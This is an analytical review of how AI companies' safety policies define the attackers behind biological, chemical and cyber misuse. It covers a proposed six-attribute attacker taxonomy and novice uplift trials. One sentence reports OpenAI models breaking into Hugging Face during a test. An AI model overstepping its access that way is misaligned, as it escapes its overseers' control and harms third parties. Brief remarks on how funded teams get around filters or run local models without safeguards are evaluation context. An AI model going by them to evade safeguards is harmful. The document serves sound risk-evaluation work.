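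In Sandbrink's terms, the lower step covers wider access to existing weapons, and the higher step covers a raised ceiling on the harm weapons can do. Companies have a good reason to pair novices with known weapons, since a novice who cannot yet make an existing weapon is unlikely to invent a better one, and a good specialist may need little help with an existing one.

Read literally, Anthropic's two thresholds do not cover a trained scientist who wants to make a known weapon. Suppose a model does little for novices but greatly improves the chances of someone like Bruce Ivins, the government microbiologist whom the FBI blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters. That help would meet neither threshold, because Ivins had far more than a basic background and anthrax was not new. Microsoft's policy refers to experts at several risk levels, so it seems less likely to miss such a case.

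The companies also measure help against different baselines. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's baseline for new weapons is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Fixed dates keep small increases from adding up unnoticed over several releases. But the comparison becomes harder every year, because testers can hardly recruit people who have had no contact with newer AI. Anthropic acknowledged this difficulty in 2025.

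### What crossing a threshold changes

At its lower threshold, Anthropic maintains filters that block dangerous requests and answers, exempts only trusted users, and pays outsiders to look for ways around its protections. At the higher threshold, it applies protections that are at least as strong to more kinds of use, looks for the most worrying routes to a new weapon, and advises policymakers on detecting them early.

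Besides its own plans, Anthropic sets out stricter recommendations for the whole industry, but says it cannot commit to following them alone. For new weapons, it recommends that even well-resourced attackers should be unlikely to get around a model's safeguards reliably or to cause a catastrophe with stolen weights. Earlier versions of its policy were firmer. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the company originally committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

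OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model that reaches its High level, and also during development for a model that reaches Critical. Google DeepMind sets a single level for biological and chemical help, which a model reaches if it helps users enough to add severe expected harm. Before releasing such a model, the company reviews a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Microsoft looks for significant help to someone seeking a biological or chemical weapon, and says it will pause if it cannot reduce the risk enough. Meta's 2025 framework, since replaced, ruled out releasing a high-risk model and required the company to stop developing a critical-risk one.

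A policy's safeguards do not always suit the attacker named in its threshold. Filters and account checks hinder a novice, who has few ways around them. A team with millions of dollars can pay people to attack the filters full time or spread its questions over many accounts, so these safeguards may be much less effective against it.

### In cyber, the operation replaces the attacker

OpenAI's High level for cybersecurity, quoted in AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, applies to a model that removes bottlenecks to larger cyber operations. A model could do this by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or by automatically finding and exploiting useful flaws. The definition mentions no attacker. OpenAI refers to "unilateral actors" and "professional hackers" elsewhere in the framework, but a tester would not need either description to decide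 whether a model had reached the threshold.

The Critical level has the same form. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), a model at this level can discover new flaws in a large number of strongly defended systems and turn them into working attacks with no step-by-step human direction, though it may need suitable tools and access. Meta uses people only as a measure of difficulty. According to Zhang, its policy refers to things that expert teams would need at least a month on average to find, and the test is whether a model makes finding them much cheaper or faster.

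Anthropic's current policy has no cyber threshold. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) listed cyber operations as a subject for continuing assessment, with examples such as complex malware and large intrusions that are hard to detect. Anthropic says its separate legal compliance document covers cyber offence and sorts model capabilities into tiers. Zhang examined the March 2026 edition of that document and the main policy, and recorded no description of a cyber attacker in either.

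A threshold that describes the operation makes sense because if a model can plan and carry out an attack by itself, the skill of the person who started it matters much less. It also covers an attack that nobody requested, as when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test. A threshold that began with "a low-skilled actor" would fit that incident poorly.

But a threshold based on automation can miss help that falls short of full automation. AI Lab Watch, a newsletter that follows AI companies' safety practices, objects that models may make human hackers far more effective before they automate anything. For example, a model might let a criminal gang attack ten companies in the time it used to need for one, while the gang still makes every important decision. The damage could be large. A company would notice this increase if it measured how much the model helped the gang, but might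 miss it if it waited for full automation.

A policy that leaves out the attacker can still use vague adjectives. "Reasonably hardened" is no easier to test than "well-resourced" unless the company says which defences a target has. A small firm's office network and a power company's control system might both qualify.

Microsoft is the main exception among the five because it grades cyber attackers by skill. Amazon, which is not one of the five, describes a moderately skilled person with an undergraduate-level understanding of offensive cyber work.

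### Who is missing from the twelve policies

Zhang collected every passage in which the twelve developers described an attacker, for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cohere, Naver, Nvidia and xAI described no attacker in either field, though some of them discuss the dangers. The other eight described someone who might misuse a model to make a weapon. Their descriptions of cyberattackers were less detailed. For example, the Emirati company G42 referred only to "a determined actor" and some techniques that such a person might use.

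Anthropic, Amazon and Microsoft each attach a level of education to at least one of their terms for attackers, and G42 describes someone with only introductory biology experience. In the passages Zhang quotes, Google DeepMind and Meta rank attackers by resources or skill without saying where one grade ends and the next begins. Amazon's "non-subject matter expert" could be a school leaver or a professor of physics, who would need very different amounts of help.

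The fullest description comes from Magic, a company that builds AI for writing software. Its 2024 policy describes a malicious person with the ability of a talented computer science undergraduate, who works for three months, spends $1 million on computing, and then has a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. A tester can use most of this to decide whom to recruit for a trial, how long to give them and how much computing to allow.

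The budget helps determine how many attempts a test should allow. Suppose, for illustration, that each attempt costs $100 in computing, has a one in a thousand chance of success, and is independent of the others. Five attempts give about a 0.5% chance of at least one success, and a hundred give about 10%. Magic's attacker could afford 10,000, which would make success almost certain. This calculation suits a task the attacker can practise in private, such as looking for a flaw in a copy of a program. It suits an attack on a working power station less well, because thousands of failed attempts would probably attract attention.

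A detailed profile can still be unrealistic. Magic's attacker has an undergraduate's skill but $1 million for computing, which few undergraduates have and which is the largest budget RAND gives a crime syndicate. A company that tested only this profile would learn little about experts with less money. Magic also does not define "substantial chance". But the profile is specific enough for outsiders to see these problems and argue about them, which is hard to do with a term like "well-resourced".

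Zhang finds the failure to specify attackers hardest to reconcile with what companies say about realistic testing. OpenAI aims for tests that approximate the upper end of what attackers could get out of a model, and Microsoft wants testers to account for the resources real attackers would have. Nobody can check whether a test meets these aims without knowing which attackers the company has in mind.

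The survey also covers only developers that publish safety policies. Zhang notes that DeepSeek, MiniMax and other major developers of open-weight models have disclosed little about the attackers they consider. These companies give up control of a model when they release it, so they depend more than others on anticipating the right attackers beforehand.

### From a state programme to a team

Anthropic has rewritten its description of the stronger attacker more than once. In March 2025, it added a threshold for models that substantially help "moderately resourced state programs" that have relevant expert teams. By April 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) covered any threat actor and gave "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" as the example. In May, Anthropic (2026) announced another revision, saying only that it would better track the threat the company was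 concerned about. The current policy refers to a well-resourced team and adds the note about millions of dollars and recent PhDs.

The attacker no longer has to be a state. A wealthy private group with qualified scientists now fits the description, and there could be many more such groups than states willing to build biological weapons. Anthropic also says it means teams that real attackers could realistically have, which excludes a group with unlimited money and perfect discipline.

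In practice, the attacker may have changed less than its label. According to an appendix to Anthropic's 2025 policy, a model met the older threshold only if it could raise a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to roughly the level of a world-class, state-backed weapons team. The starting team did not have to belong to a state, so a tester who recruited recent PhDs in 2025 could reasonably recruit similar people today.

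The help a model must provide has changed more. Under the older wording, substantially speeding up a state's existing work or removing major technical barriers was enough. The current threshold requires a new weapon and covers the whole process from design to use. This makes it harder to reach in one way, because a model that helped a state produce an old weapon much faster might no longer count. It is also easier in another way, because a model has to replace one rare specialist rather than raise an entire team to world-class level. Anthropic also dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from these thresholds, though its compliance document still covers them.

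Anthropic's definition of the novice has become less precise over the same period. In 2025, Anthropic assumed that people at the lower threshold had an undergraduate degree, funding and up to a year, but no specialist expertise at the start. The current policy still specifies the degree, but not the funding or the time. Evaluators could therefore claim that either a two-week or a one-year trial represents this attacker, though a year leaves much more time to learn from mistakes.

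Anthropic has made "well-resourced" clearer since Zhang's survey, but its definition applies only to its own policy. A group with a few million dollars would fall in the third of Righetti's five classes of biological attacker, "somewhat capable". Google DeepMind uses the term for states, which can spend hundreds of times as much. A reader who applied Anthropic's definition to Google DeepMind's policy would badly underestimate the attacker.

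### What governments ask for

Governments have mostly asked companies to explain how they manage risk and let them choose which attackers to consider. NIST's draft guidance on misuse, AI 800-1, is the most specific about users because each of its threat profiles must include an actor. A developer following it would have to consider who would use the model, and how, when setting a threshold for automated hacking. But the guidance is voluntary. It also defines no standard actors, so two companies could follow it carefully and still test for different attackers.

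The European Union's Code of Practice lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks and large-scale cyberattacks among the risks that companies must assess. For both, the concern is that a model might lower the barriers for malicious actors or increase the harm they could achieve. Companies that sign the Code must work out scenarios for these risks. When they test a model, they should try as hard to draw out its abilities as the relevant attackers realistically could, which is difficult without an attacker in mind. The Code makes companies specify who might try to steal a model, but it does not require them to publish a profile of the attackers who might use it.

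The Code also requires risk tiers, which sort AI systems rather than attackers. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), which drew on a meeting of experts at Oxford, argues that such tiers should reflect expected harm, which combines how likely harm is with how severe it would be. A company cannot estimate expected harm from a model's abilities alone, because it also depends on what users can do. The paper suggests that government AI security institutes supply information about attackers, since AI companies are not well placed to know how many groups want a biological weapon or what skills those groups have.

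California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. For weapons, the law covers a model that gives "expert-level assistance" and contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It does not specify whether the person receiving that assistance is a novice or an expert. For cyberattacks, it covers models that act without meaningful human oversight, and again does not specify who the attacker is.

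A company can therefore comply with California's law without naming any attackers. OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework explaining how its practices fit the Californian and European rules, and says its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation.

### How precise should the wording be?

One reason for companies to keep their wording loose is that threats change. A detailed description of the dangerous hackers of 2024 might leave a company preparing for the wrong attackers in 2026. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that clear thresholds for extreme cyber risk are inherently difficult to set. New flaws appear while owners fix old ones, and an ability that is advanced today may later become an ordinary part of defence. The same ability can also help both attackers and defenders, since a defender has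 to find a flaw before fixing it.

Secrecy is another reason. Anthropic's 2025 policy mentions a list of specific weapons-related abilities that would call for stronger safeguards. The company treated the list as sensitive and planned to share it with government institutes and the Frontier Model Forum. A public list could show attackers which steps specialists consider most important.

A company may also want room for judgement. If its policy defines attackers too precisely, for example by covering only undergraduates, staff could dismiss a dangerous result because the attacker in the test had a master's degree. Anthropic says fixed lists of safeguards for future models proved too rigid. It now prefers to state what a developer must argue about a model's risk and which attackers the argument should address.

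These reasons don't justify all the vagueness in the policies. Companies have good reason to keep a list of dangerous abilities secret, but describing an attacker's education, budget and time reveals almost nothing about how to build a weapon. Anthropic and Magic have both published such details. Anthropic's preference for arguments over lists makes it more important to define the attacker clearly, because arguing that a model is safe requires specifying which attackers it is safe from. A company can close the loophole by also considering people slightly above and below its attacker profile.

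Loose wording also hides disagreements about how much risk is acceptable. AI Lab Watch notes that OpenAI's High level for biology could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. Among a million people with the right background, that would be 100 potential attackers or a million. Two employees could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the model had crossed the threshold. Even with a more exact definition of "novice", the policy would still need to specify what share of novices must succeed.

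A company can revise a precise attacker profile as easily as a vague one when threats change, which weakens the strongest argument for flexibility. The risk is that a company revises a threshold because its models are approaching it. Zhang notes that in February 2026, while the older threshold was in force, Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that its newest model would help moderately resourced state programmes. The company changed the threshold within months. The change may well have been an improvement, since the older wording excluded private groups that could be just as dangerous, but outsiders cannot judge this from Anthropic's one-line explanation in May. If a company published the old and new profiles together and assessed the same model against both, readers could see whether the profile had improved or the threshold had only become harder to reach.

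## Can one scheme describe attackers in both fields?

A company that published its old and new attacker profiles side by side would need a common set of terms, which cybersecurity and biosecurity don't have. RAND classifies attackers by hacking skill, Righetti classifies them by biology degrees, and neither covers how well an attacker can use AI. Zhang proposes a single taxonomy for anyone testing whether a model could help with a cyberattack or with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The taxonomy began as a master's project and draws on published research rather than new interviews or experiments.

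### Six attributes and 29 tiers

A profile gives an actor one tier for each of six attributes. Infrastructure has four tiers and the other five attributes have five each, for a total of 29.

| Attribute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication (S) | Prompts existing AI services | Runs its own models | Builds tools and workflows around models | Alters model weights | Does what the field thought impossible |
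| Prior domain knowledge (P) | None relevant | Knows concepts, follows instructions | Some expertise, can plan an approach | Does the work and solves problems alone | Intuitive mastery |
| Organisational capacity (C) | One to four people doing everything | 4–12 people, informal leader | 12–30 people, defined roles | 30–100 people, central command | 100 or more, with lasting institutional knowledge |
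| Operational infrastructure (I) | Publicly available | Restricted, controlled by others | Purpose-built, controlled by the actor | Large permanent facilities | – |
| Financial capacity (F) | Under $1,000 | $1,000–$50,000 | $50,000–$1 million | $1 million–$10 million | Over $10 million |
| Time horizon (T) | Under a day | A day to a week | A week to a month | One to six months | Over six months |

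Technical sophistication means skill with AI, so an expert virologist who has only typed questions into a chatbot is S1. Zhang adapted the sophistication tiers from STIX, the format for exchanging reports about attackers. Prior domain knowledge is what the actor knows about the harmful field without help from AI. Separating the two helps measure uplift, because prior knowledge is part of the baseline, while skill with AI affects how much the actor can gain from a model. The knowledge tiers draw on Ouagrham-Gormley's division into novices, sub-experts and experts, and on Collins's work on tacit knowledge.

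Each organisational tier adds one feature: first a leader, then defined roles, then central command, then knowledge that remains when individual members leave. Most of these tiers follow a model of terrorist organisations that the researcher Joshua Kilberg applied to 254 cases. Infrastructure covers what the actor can already use, and anything it could still buy counts as financial capacity.

### Where the money and time boundaries come from

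Zhang set the money boundaries by looking for clusters in what past attackers spent, then compared those boundaries with the prices of computing, hacking tools and laboratory equipment. The main source is Oftedal's study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. The higher tiers are based on a few well-known cases. The attacks of 11 September 2001 fall near the top of F3, and Aum Shinrikyo's nerve agent programme, which cost about $69 million in 2026 dollars, is well into F5.

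These figures measure what attackers spent, but the attribute is meant to measure how much money they had available. The cheapest case, the stabbing of a British member of parliament in 2010, cost at most $75, which doesn't show whether the attacker was poor. The top tier is also very wide. It includes Aum and all four state biological weapons programmes in Righetti's figures, although the Soviet programme cost more than a thousand times as much as South Africa's. Zhang calls this tier preliminary because there is so little evidence about expensive operations.

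The time boundaries combine two kinds of data. For physical attacks, Zhang uses a database of 1,360 American terrorism cases, of which 272 had usable dates. About 5% of those took less than a day to plan, and 98% took less than three years. Zhang gives quartiles of 20, 95 and 285 days, but also says that the middle half of the plots took between 20 and about 95 days. Those quartiles would put the middle half between 20 and 285 days. If the quartiles are right, between a quarter and a half of the plots took more than six months. The taxonomy puts all these longer plots in T5, together with state programmes that lasted decades.

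For cyberattacks, Zhang uses figures from the security company Mandiant on how long intruders stayed in a network before anyone detected them. The median in 2025 was 14 days, and about 12% of intrusions lasted more than six months. Zhang acknowledges that the terrorism data covers preparation while the Mandiant data covers the attack itself, and treats both as rough proxies. Detection time also depends on the defender, so a patient spy whom a good security team catches on the second day looks the same in the data as a thief who never planned to stay longer.

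### Two worked profiles and a coding problem

Zhang's first example is a radicalised graduate researcher trained in microbiology. The researcher works alone, can use a shared university laboratory, has little money and has been planning for several months. Zhang codes this profile as S2, P3, C1, I2, F1, T4. The second example is a group of five criminals who want quick money. They have an informal leader, commercial hacking tools, rented infrastructure and moderate funds, but know little about their targets. Zhang codes the group as S3, P2, C2, I3, F3, T2.

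The two profiles need different tests, which an evaluator who described both as "moderately capable" would miss. The researcher already knows the biology, so Zhang suggests measuring whether a model helps participants with doctorates or postdoctoral experience with planning and logistics. The criminals mainly lack knowledge, so a test should measure whether the model speeds up research on targets and reduces the expertise that particular attacks require.

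Three of the twelve codes, however, don't match the descriptions. The researcher has little experience of AI beyond consumer services, which fits S1, but Zhang assigns S2, the tier for people who run their own models. Zhang describes the criminals' skill with AI as "intermediate", the name of the S2 tier, but codes it S3. Zhang also codes their infrastructure I3, which is for infrastructure that the actor controls, although theirs is rented. Infrastructure that a landlord or supplier can take away belongs in I2, and computing that anyone can rent might only be I1.

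The first mismatch matters most because an S1 user has to get past the safeguards of a company's chatbot, while an S2 user can avoid them by running a downloaded model. Two evaluators could therefore both claim to have tested Zhang's graduate researcher and still get very different results. One might follow the code and give participants a model to run themselves, while the other might follow the description and give them a chatbot.

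Two people coding the same actor would therefore probably disagree often. Even if they agreed on each attribute 90% of the time, they would agree on all six only about 53% of the time (0.9⁶), assuming disagreements on different attributes are unrelated. Zhang's codes match Zhang's own descriptions in nine cases out of twelve (75%). At that rate, two people would agree on all six attributes about 18% of the time. Twelve codes are far too few to estimate a real rate, and a difference of one tier is often harmless. Zhang also lets evaluators give a range, such as T1 to T3, when they are unsure.

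Some of the disagreement would come from the definitions. Groups of exactly 4, 12, 30 or 100 people each fit two organisational tiers, although Zhang says that the tiers don't overlap. Size and structure can also conflict. A gang of five with strictly defined roles has the size of C2 and the structure of C3.

Zhang assessed the taxonomy against thirteen published conditions for a good classification, such as being concise and easy to extend, and judged that it met them. Zhang does not report a reliability test, which would compare the codes that several people give the same written descriptions. A comparison with company ratings in Zhang's paper suggests that such a test would be worth doing. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon studied six agencies that rate companies' environmental, social and governance records, and found correlations of only 0.38 to 0.71 between the agencies' ratings. Differences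 in the attributes the agencies chose contributed 38% of the divergence. A shared list of attributes would remove that part, but raters could still measure the same attribute differently.

### One group on three scales

Suppose five people have $50,000 and six months. Their tier depends on what else they can do, so the table shows two versions of the group.

| Scale | Five experienced hackers with bachelor's degrees in computing | Five biologists with doctorates and no hacking experience |
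|---|---|---|
| RAND | Between OC2 and OC3 | Roughly OC1 |
| Righetti | Non-expert individuals, the lowest class | Highly skilled individuals, the second class |
| Zhang | C2, F2 or F3, T4 or T5; high P for cyberattacks, low P for biology | C2, F2 or F3, T4 or T5; low P for cyberattacks, high P for biology |

On RAND's scale, the hackers have more people, money and time than the lone professional in OC2. They have about as much time as the crime syndicate in OC3, but half the people and a twentieth of the money. Each class covers operations up to roughly the level it describes, so a strict reader would put the hackers in OC3, but RAND advises readers to choose the class that fits best and adjust their defences for the differences. The biologists have far more time and money than the amateur in OC1 but less security skill. If one of them worked for the AI company, they would move to OC3 as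 insiders.

Righetti's classes reverse the order because they are based on biological skill. They also omit time, although time makes this group unusual. Righetti estimates elsewhere that only about 16% of the people willing to spend a month on such a project would continue for six months. The classes have no obvious place for someone with a master's degree either, since the lowest class stops at a bachelor's and the next requires a doctorate.

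A group of five people with $50,000 and six months falls exactly on two boundaries of Zhang's scale. $50,000 separates F2 from F3, and six months separates T4 from T5. Even if an evaluator chooses a level for each, the group's AI skill, domain knowledge and infrastructure remain unknown, which leaves 5 × 5 × 4 = 100 possible profiles. This is inconvenient, but it correctly reflects how little an evaluator can infer about what the group could do from its size, money and time.

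Zhang's taxonomy therefore gives the two fields a common vocabulary, but not a single rating for each actor. The same five people need one profile for cyberattacks and another for biological attacks, because their knowledge of the two differs. Their infrastructure may differ too, since a private laboratory doesn't help with a cyberattack. Even Aum Shinrikyo's chemical and biological programmes would need separate profiles.

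### A single tier or a profile?

The 29 tiers can combine into 5⁵ × 4 = 12,500 profiles. Most pairs of profiles have no clear order, because one outranks another only if it is at least as high on all six attributes. For two profiles picked at random, the chance that the first is at least as high as the second is 60% on an attribute with five tiers and 62.5% on the one with four. The chance that this holds for all six is 0.6⁵ × 0.625, or about 5%. The reverse order is equally likely, so evaluators could rank only about one pair in ten. The share would be higher among real attackers, whose strengths tend to go together, but many pairs would still have no clear order.

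Adding up the tier numbers doesn't settle which attacker is more capable, because the ranking depends on how the numbers are weighted. The graduate researcher's numbers add up to 13 and the criminals' to 15, so the criminals look more capable. If knowledge and time count double, the researcher leads 20 to 19. The taxonomy doesn't show which weights are right, and the right weights probably differ between fields and between attacks.

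A single tier avoids the problem because someone has already made that judgement. RAND acknowledges that attackers vary in funding, expertise, numbers, access and infrastructure, and deliberately simplifies these into one scale. It argues that AI companies and policymakers need ordered classes of attacker to match rising model capabilities with rising security requirements. It also publishes what each class assumes, so that a company facing a different attacker can adjust. The scale has also proved easy to reuse, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reused it for training methods.

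A single set of tiers assumes that an attacker who is stronger in one respect is also stronger in the others. This is reasonable when comparing a hobbyist with an intelligence agency, but it works badly for uneven attackers such as Lapsus$, whose access far exceeded its technical skill, or a lone scientist with a good laboratory and no money.

The better description depends on the decision. A company protecting its weights has to choose one set of defences, and a tier is enough to compare the cost and strength of the options. An evaluator has to recruit particular people and give them particular tools, and "OC2" isn't detailed enough for that. But the evaluator doesn't need all 12,500 profiles. Sandia's matrix kept eight profiles out of thousands of combinations and ranked them, and AI developers could likewise agree on a few profiles for each field. They would still have to check regularly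 that the profiles covered every important attacker.

### Money buys skill, and time can replace it

Zhang says evaluators assess each attribute independently, and a tier on one does not constrain the others. This makes sense as a rule for filling in a form, because it lets an evaluator record a rich group with no scientists. It is less convincing as a description of attackers, since some combinations are absurd, such as an institution of more than a hundred people with under $1,000 and less than a day to act. More importantly, attackers can use one strength to gain another.

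Money is the clearest example. Suppose the group with $50,000 buys a high-end AI processor, which Zhang prices at about $40,000. Its infrastructure improves, but it has only about $10,000 left for everything else. An evaluator who rates its money before the purchase and its infrastructure afterwards counts the same $40,000 twice. The group could also use some of its money to hire an expert. A profile therefore has to describe the actor at a particular moment, normally the start, and a test should let participants spend the money only once.

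Time can replace knowledge, though more slowly. Righetti's analysis stops at two years because the educational classes blur after that, since someone with a bachelor's degree could use the time to earn a doctorate. Zhang notes that more time lets an actor learn, wait for good conditions and recover from failures. A P2 actor with several years may therefore be more dangerous than a P3 actor with a week, even though neither profile outranks the other.

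An S2 user can benefit from S4 skill with AI without having it, by downloading a model that someone else has altered. An evaluator who limits S2 participants to the original version of an open-weight model may therefore underestimate what they could do.

Money and time cannot always make up for missing skill, as Aum's failure with biological weapons showed. It is therefore still worth recording an attacker's attributes separately instead of assigning a single tier based on budget.

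### Writing down the actor before the test

In medicine, researchers often register a trial before it begins, stating who will take part and which results they will measure. This makes it harder to change the plan after seeing the results. Zhang proposes that AI developers likewise specify attackers before an evaluation begins. Each attribute would fix part of the evaluation. The table shows this for the graduate researcher, using S1 to match the written description.

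| Attribute | What it decides | Graduate researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | How participants may use or alter the model | A consumer chatbot and prompts only |
| Prior domain knowledge | Whom to recruit, and which steps they can already do | Trained microbiologists, not undergraduates |
| Organisational capacity | Whether people work alone or share tasks | One person working alone |
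| Operational infrastructure | The software and equipment available | The resources of a shared university laboratory |
| Financial capacity | The budget for computing and purchases | Under $1,000 |
| Time horizon | The length of the test | One to six months |

Some of these choices can change the result considerably. Zhang cites research by the UK AI Security Institute showing that models succeed at more cyber tasks when given more computing power, so a test that limits it may underestimate a well-funded attacker. Participants also need time to learn an unfamiliar set-up, which real attackers would already know. For actors with some knowledge, Zhang suggests giving hints on the steps they could already manage, so that an early mistake doesn't hide how much the model helps later.

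Without a written profile, a developer can see the results before deciding which attacker the participants represented. A dated profile would reveal this.

Under Zhang's proposal, developers would put their profiles in their safety policies and, when they release a model, explain how each test covered the six attributes. An outside auditor would check that the tests matched the profiles. A public registry would record the profiles before the results were known and show which tiers nobody had tested, but leave out details that could help an attacker.

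Evaluators could not follow every profile exactly. A six-month trial may finish after a newer model has replaced the one it tested, so developers will often use shorter trials. They could still record the difference, for example by stating that they used a two-week test to represent a T4 attacker and explaining why. Readers could then judge whether two weeks was enough.

Registration would not ensure that a developer chose the right attacker. A developer could register a test that assumes an amateur with $500 and a weekend, run it as promised, and report that its model gave little help. The registry would show that the developer had tested only the lowest tiers, but someone would still need the authority to require a harder test.

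## How is uplift tested for each class of attacker?

Once a developer has specified which attacker it is concerned about, testers recruit students or professionals in place of real criminals or terrorists and give them certain tools, a deadline and limited computing power. These choices are meant to match the attacker's tier, but each can make the simulated attacker more or less capable than a real one in that tier.

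In an uplift trial, the participants represent the attacker's skill, and the tools they are given represent the attacker's access and money. A student at a good university may learn faster than most people with the same education, but has less reason to persevere than someone with a cause. Providing a stocked laboratory makes the attacker look too capable, because a real one would have to buy the equipment and hide it. Forbidding participants to ask friends for help has the opposite effect. A two-week trial reveals little about what someone could do in a year, and testers may set the computing limit to suit their own budget rather than the attacker's.

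A comparison group that works under the same conditions without AI removes part of the error, since a free laboratory helps both groups. It can't remove all of the error because, if a task is so hard that almost everyone fails or so easy that almost everyone succeeds, the two groups will get similar results however useful the AI is.

### Novices in the laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report what they describe as the largest and longest trial of whether AI helps novices with complex laboratory work. They recruited 153 people around Boston who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, they worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers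 randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

The researchers set five tasks that together resembled producing a virus from its genetic sequence, and used a virus not known to cause disease. They gave participants goals but no instructions, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI. The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four people with AI did (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%).

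Nine successes are too few to show whether AI helped. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting a novice's chances by about three-quarters or multiplying them by more than two and a half. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because the actual rates were much lower, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success, which would have raised the rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

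The researchers then combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that there is about an 86% chance that AI helps at all. They had not planned this analysis before the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result, but the AI group also did better on other measures. It had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. In the task of growing cells, 69% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% without it, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner on average. The difference in success rates fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

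The trial simulates a patient amateur who is given an equipped laboratory. Participants did not have to buy materials, set up equipment or join the tasks into one continuous project, so a real amateur would probably do worse. The models also ran without the filters that companies use to block dangerous requests. In other ways, the trial may have underestimated a real amateur. Participants could not study after hours or ask anyone for help. They had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never showed a model a photograph of their work, although the models could interpret images.

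The trial also provides some evidence about tacit knowledge. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which makes sense if novices need to see how an expert's hands move. But more than half of the group without AI managed to grow cells, a task the researchers had expected to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor. Tacit knowledge seems to be a high barrier for some laboratory work and a fairly low one for other work that experts would have put in the same category.

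### Novices at a computer

A study by the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found a much larger effect in work that needs no laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours allowed for the longest. (The lead author is not the Zhang who proposed the six-attribute taxonomy.) Ten people without a scientific background answered written questions over two months, using AI for some tasks and only the internet for others. Another 47 with technical backgrounds and programming experience did longer computing tasks, usually one each.

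AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, or about three and a half times as high. The researchers describe this as 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. The interval around it runs from 2.63 to 6.87, so even the lower end is a substantial gain. The sample size is a weaker point, because ten participants answered all the written questions, and a different ten might have used AI better or worse.

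One of the tests was the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions written by specialists about problems that arise in virology laboratories. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that in the test's original study, the best model scored 43.8%, while virologists answering questions in their own specialities scored 22.1%. Novices in the Scale AI and SecureBio study scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, which was higher than the virologists' score but far below what the best model had scored by itself. Novices with AI also beat the experts on two of the other three tests that had expert scores.

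Scores on the virology test are low partly because each question lists several statements, and a participant has to pick out every true one to get the mark. This marking also magnifies differences between people. Suppose, with invented figures, that a novice judges 60% of statements correctly without AI and 80% with it. On a question with five independent statements, that one-third improvement in accuracy roughly quadruples the chance of a fully correct answer, from about 8% to 33%.

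Measured uplift also depends on what the group without AI is given, since "internet only" can mean anything from a blank search page to the right document. In one long virology problem, Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the scientific paper on which the problem was based, and the group without AI scored slightly higher than the group with it, at 58% against 53%. They think this happened because participants no longer had to find the right source, which was the hard part. The result is only suggestive, because they accidentally left out part of the instructions for that problem.

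### Why both results can be right

The gap between the two studies is probably not due to chance. The laboratory trial was small, but it had a 73% probability of detecting a tripling of the odds, and the computer study's estimate was more than a tripling. The choice of models doesn't explain the gap either, because participants in both studies could use OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, among others.

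The difference is that a novice taking a written test can copy a correct AI answer and get the mark without understanding it, while a novice in a laboratory still has to spot bad advice and carry out the work by hand. Hong and colleagues saw this in the records of what participants asked. The models gave good step-by-step help with growing cells but often recommended the wrong materials for a harder task. Participants with AI therefore submitted their first orders sooner than the others but were no more likely to order the right things. In Sandberg and Nelson's chain of steps, AI helped most with planning, while most attempts failed at the physical work.

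Neither study measures what current models can do. The laboratory participants got GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 only in the last weeks of the trial, and Anthropic has since released Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* mentions a later analysis which argues that such trials understate the risk, because analysts overestimate how much of a barrier tacit knowledge is and newer models can guide a user accurately through comparable work. But in 2025 models already gave better written answers than experts, and few novices turned those answers into finished laboratory work. Only another laboratory trial could show whether novices can do so with current models.

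### Hackers with and without AI

Cyberattacks should be easier to study, because the whole attack takes place on computers. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* sorted participants into skill tiers, gave half of them AI models from 2025, including o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and asked everyone to complete three attacks from start to finish. The estimated uplift in completed attacks was generally not statistically significant in any tier, and there was only limited evidence that novices gained more than others. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI, so these attacks, like the core laboratory sequence, could hardly have revealed a difference.

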